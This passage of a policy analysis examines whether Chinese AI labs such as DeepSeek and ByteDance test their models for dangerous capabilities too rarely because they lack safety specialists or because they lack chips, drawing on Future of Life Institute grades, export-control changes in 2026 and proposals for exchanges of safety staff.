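DeepSeek has been hiring some kinds of evaluators, but it hasn't visibly looked for anyone to test whether its models are dangerous. The closest roles are the security specialists it advertised for in November. We therefore can't say that DeepSeek tried and failed to hire people for that testing.

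A defender of the premise could reply that DeepSeek doesn't advertise for these people because it knows there are hardly any, or because it approaches them privately. Either is possible, but companies do advertise for rare skills when they badly want them, as ByteDance has just done.

#### ByteDance's new safety team

In October 2026 Seed, ByteDance's model-building division, created a team called Alignment & Preparedness and began a worldwide search for ten researchers. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) described this as a rare case of a major Chinese developer publicly disclosing a dedicated frontier-safety effort. The team will do safety training, automatically test models for vulnerabilities, monitor their behaviour and prepare for emerging risks. The posts are in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California.

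This unit is separate from the 1,000-person data department that ByteDance set up in August, and is probably the "new safety department" that Concordia AI mentioned. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*, the unit's leader, Yan Lin, reports directly to the head of Seed, and its work includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. ByteDance staffed it partly by moving in its existing Responsible AI team and some people who worked on chat models.

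ByteDance formed a safety team within weeks by reassigning people, which counts against the idea that labs can't get safety staff. But the people it transferred may know more about content and chatbots than about pathogens. DeepSeek has no known safety team to move, so its managers would have to take people from the research groups that build its models.

Ten posts equal 11 to 22 per cent of the 45 to 90 people who, CMLKevin and Sun estimate, work on alignment and harm reduction at nine Chinese developers. If ByteDance fills them from its rivals, the total number of testers in China won't change, and a smaller company could end up with fewer. Hiring in San Jose would bring in people from outside that pool. Whether ByteDance fills the posts by spring 2027, and with people who have tested models before, would be some of the first direct evidence on how hard recruiting is.

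In the announcement, Seed promised the team computing power and research resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams. This may be a selling point for recruits, who know that safety teams often struggle to get chips. But ByteDance evidently thought the team would need computing power as well as people.

### Would more specialists mean more tests?

If being small limited a company's safety work, larger companies should do more of it. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index provides a rough check. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June, and the Institute averaged their scores on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is zero. The table gives the overall result and the grade for risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability evaluations, elicitation, trials with human participants, outside testing and rewards for finding flaws.

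| Company | Based in | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom | C | 2.01 | C+ |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba | China | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 | D- |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F |
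| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F |

Alibaba is far larger than Z.ai but has almost the same score. It did better than DeepSeek overall, mainly on current harms, safety frameworks and governance, but both failed on risk assessment, the part that matters most here. Alibaba's size has not led to published frontier testing.

xAI, Elon Musk's company, can buy chips that American law keeps from the Chinese labs, yet it failed overall, and its D- for risk assessment was only slightly better than theirs. The reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Mistral, a much smaller company than the American leaders, isn't subject to the export controls either and came last. The reviewers said its leaders consistently played down frontier risk. Neither ample chips nor ample staff seems to be enough on its own.

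The grades are a crude measure. They reward disclosure, and Z.ai was the only Chinese company that answered the Institute's survey. A gap of 0.01 between two averages of seven people's opinions is too small to mean anything. Alibaba's total staff is also a poor guide to the size of the Qwen team, which might be as small as Moonshot. An F can go to a company that tests nothing or to one that tests but doesn't disclose it.

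Changes over time are a little more informative. DeepSeek's grade fell from a D in the winter 2025 edition to an F in summer 2026, even though its technical staff grew considerably in that time. Z.ai's and xAI's grades also fell, so the reviewers may simply have become stricter.

Graylin's finding that Chinese labs treat safety as compliance fits these grades, as does Lianhe Zaobao's report that Chinese model developers have mostly run safety and alignment work as part of company-wide compliance. Compliance staff do what the rules require, and the rules don't require tests for bioweapons risks. The Institute's reviewers made a similar complaint about Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, writing that deferring entirely to the government on the most advanced systems amounts to "complete passivity." If that is accurate, extra specialists would spend their time on filings, filters and products.

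The best reply is that specialists change what a company wants. Without them, no one argues to managers for the missing tests. A small team finds problems, writes them up and asks for more time. ByteDance's recruitment post can be read this way. In it, Seed said that as models become more capable, safety will determine whether companies can deploy them at scale, which turns it from a compliance cost into part of the product.

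There isn't much evidence for this reply. ByteDance's managers had already decided that safety mattered when they advertised for the team. The American companies have the largest safety teams, but the Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally near their own danger thresholds. More specialists may well lead a company to run more tests without making it more willing to act on the results.

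### What would settle the question

The clearest evidence would come from comparing a lab's testing before and after it gained chips but kept the same staff, or gained specialists but kept the same chips. Several events in 2026 come close to these conditions.

| Time in 2026 | What changed | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| June to November | Much more money and staff, mostly engineers | DeepSeek |
| July to August | About 10,000 H200 chips each | ByteDance, Tencent |
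| October | A frontier-safety team with ten new posts | ByteDance |
| November | No more licensed H200s from Nvidia, limits on renting abroad | All |

ByteDance and Tencent are the most useful pair to compare. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported on 19 August that each had received its chips in recent weeks. Two months later ByteDance announced its safety team, and Tencent doesn't appear to have announced anything similar. If a lack of chips was limiting safety testing, we would expect both companies to have tested more from the autumn. If the limit was a lack of specialists, ByteDance's testing should increase in 2027 while Tencent's stays the same.

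A change in published results would be easy to spot because so few exist. If ByteDance had been publishing results for 3.6 per cent of its models, the chance of it publishing them for three or more of its next ten at an unchanged rate would be under half a per cent. That assumes the releases are independent, which versions of the same model aren't. A new safety team might also just publish tests that ByteDance was already running.

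A bigger problem is that ByteDance chose to create the team. If its testing increases, the cause could be the new specialists or the decision to take safety seriously, and the comparison can't show which. The arrival of the chips is closer to a fair experiment, because governments largely decided the timing. But 10,000 chips may be a small addition to what ByteDance already had, and the company may have used them for other work. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported that analysts thought Beijing was allowing the purchases to ease a bottleneck in training.

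DeepSeek's expansion is even harder to interpret because it is gaining engineers, data centres and money at once. If it publishes no frontier tests after doubling its staff, low headcount would seem much less likely to have been the obstacle. A lack of safety specialists could still explain the absence of tests, because hardly any of the new jobs are for them.

The November restrictions allow a check in the opposite direction. They affect every lab that rented Blackwell machines abroad, whatever its priorities. If chips limit testing, those labs should test less in the first half of 2027, or test later. But if they test almost nothing now, a reduction would not be visible.

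Z.ai's long cyber evaluations of GLM-5.3 are some evidence against the view that chips are the main limit. The company ran them while already under US trade restrictions and with no reported delivery of H200s. Either it had enough computing power all along or it found some for work it wanted to do.

A company could answer the question much more directly than any of these comparisons by recording, before each release, which tests the team had planned and dropped, and whether the reason was time, skill, chips or a manager's decision. The Future of Life Institute already asks companies about their safety teams and elicitation, so it could add a question about dropped tests. Z.ai is probably the only Chinese company that would answer, though, and companies might prefer to blame chips. CMLKevin and Sun's plan to place their own staff inside the labs could provide better evidence, because it would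 show whether a lab that gained specialists without paying or recruiting them would give them models to test or assign them other work.

### What the answer means for export controls

If a shortage of specialists is what limits safety testing, relaxing the chip controls would do little to increase it. The new chips would go into training and serving models, as they probably did this summer. Tightening the controls would do little direct harm to testing, except by pulling engineers into adapting models to domestic chips.

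If a shortage of chips limits safety testing, relaxing the export controls could help, but only if the labs used some of the chips for tests. The conditions for selling H200s to China cover supplies for American buyers, the number of chips, the customers' compliance procedures and tests of the chips, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). None of them concerns how the buyer tests its models. A licence could in principle require the buyer to publish dangerous-capability results or give outside testers early access.

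The American government doesn't fully control the supply of H200s, so Chinese labs that blame Washington alone for their lack of chips are leaving out their own government's part. Eastland and Ford reported in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Washington had approved 272,000 chips for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD by May. In November, according to Financial Express, around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter mainland China, 60 times as many as either ByteDance or Tencent had received by August. Beijing wants its companies to use domestic processors, and it objects to rules that send the chips through the United States for testing and give the American government a share of the revenue. Fudan University's article adds that sending them through the United States raises fears of tampering and hidden backdoors.

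Testing needs so little computing power that it might not require a change in the rules. Under the November rule, suppliers can rent out up to about 750 H100s or H200s in a data centre without a licence. A lab that rented 700 of them could finish the invented lab's 40 hand-run tests in under five days and the automated version in about 12 days. But the lab would have to send the weights of an unreleased model to a data centre abroad, which many companies would refuse to do. A state institute in China with a few hundred chips reserved for safety testing would avoid that problem.

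If the labs' priorities are the limit on safety testing, chips affect it mainly through competition and bargaining. Most of the American debate is already about these. Domino Theory, an online magazine, summarised the debate after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May to hold talks on AI. Anthropic argued that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release products sooner and spend less time making them safe. It therefore wants tighter export controls on chips, which would also hold back its competitors. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden administration, thinks China will use safety talks to win concessions and that the United States should therefore tighten the controls while it talks.

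Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would instead consider loosening export controls in exchange for a safety agreement. Triolo warned that publicly attributing China's progress to loopholes and illicit copying would make technical discussions harder. None of the four positions depends on whether Chinese labs have enough chips to run tests. Chips can be useful in a negotiation even if the buyer would never use them for safety, and Anthropic's argument about competition would apply even to a Chinese lab with a thousand evaluators.

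Where chips take up engineers' time, the staff shortage depends partly on chip supply. Tighter chip controls would make the shortage worse, while looser ones would ease it even if labs hired no more specialists. A government that wanted to restrict frontier training but spare safety testing could try to offset the effect of tighter controls by helping labs with staffing.

### What it means for exchanges of safety staff

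If testing is limited mainly by a lack of specialists, exchanges could improve it more than chips could. A few Chinese testers who spent six months at AISI or METR could go home and train others, easing the shortage of mentors. Britain's vetting of Chinese students and American scrutiny of Chinese researchers would then hinder safety work as well as protect security.

It isn't obvious who would take part on the Chinese side, since Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA wasn't set up to test models itself. Triolo suggests that institutions such as Shanghai AI Laboratory could be counterparts for technical work on evaluation. An exchange with them would reach DeepSeek or Moonshot only if those companies later hired the participants or let them test unreleased models.

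Exchanges also carry risks. Someone who learns to draw out a model's full hacking ability also learns how to make it a better hacker, and some details of biological tests are dangerous in themselves. Host institutions would probably begin with published methods and cyber or misuse tests on open-weight models. Misuse is also an easier subject politically. Graylin thinks Chinese officials are more likely to cooperate on stopping criminals who use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks than on preventing loss of control. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, wants the government talks to produce a protocol that keeps powerful models away from "nonstate actors". Such a protocol would be hard to reconcile with publishing a model's weights.

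If the labs can already find specialists but don't want them, an exchange would train people for jobs that don't exist. Chinese graduates interested in AI safety already face that lack of jobs. Governments would do better to give the companies a reason to test their models for safety. Several people in Shanghai told Graylin, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also describes a proposal for countries to share test suites and recognise each other's results. If passing one set of tests could satisfy buyers in many countries, Chinese companies would have a commercial reason to employ testers.

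Foreign customers could create some of the same demand without a treaty, since the labs' growth now depends on them. A European bank considering Kimi could ask Moonshot for its cyber results before signing a contract. But this works only for customers who buy a service from the developer, because anyone who downloads the weights can do so without contacting Moonshot.
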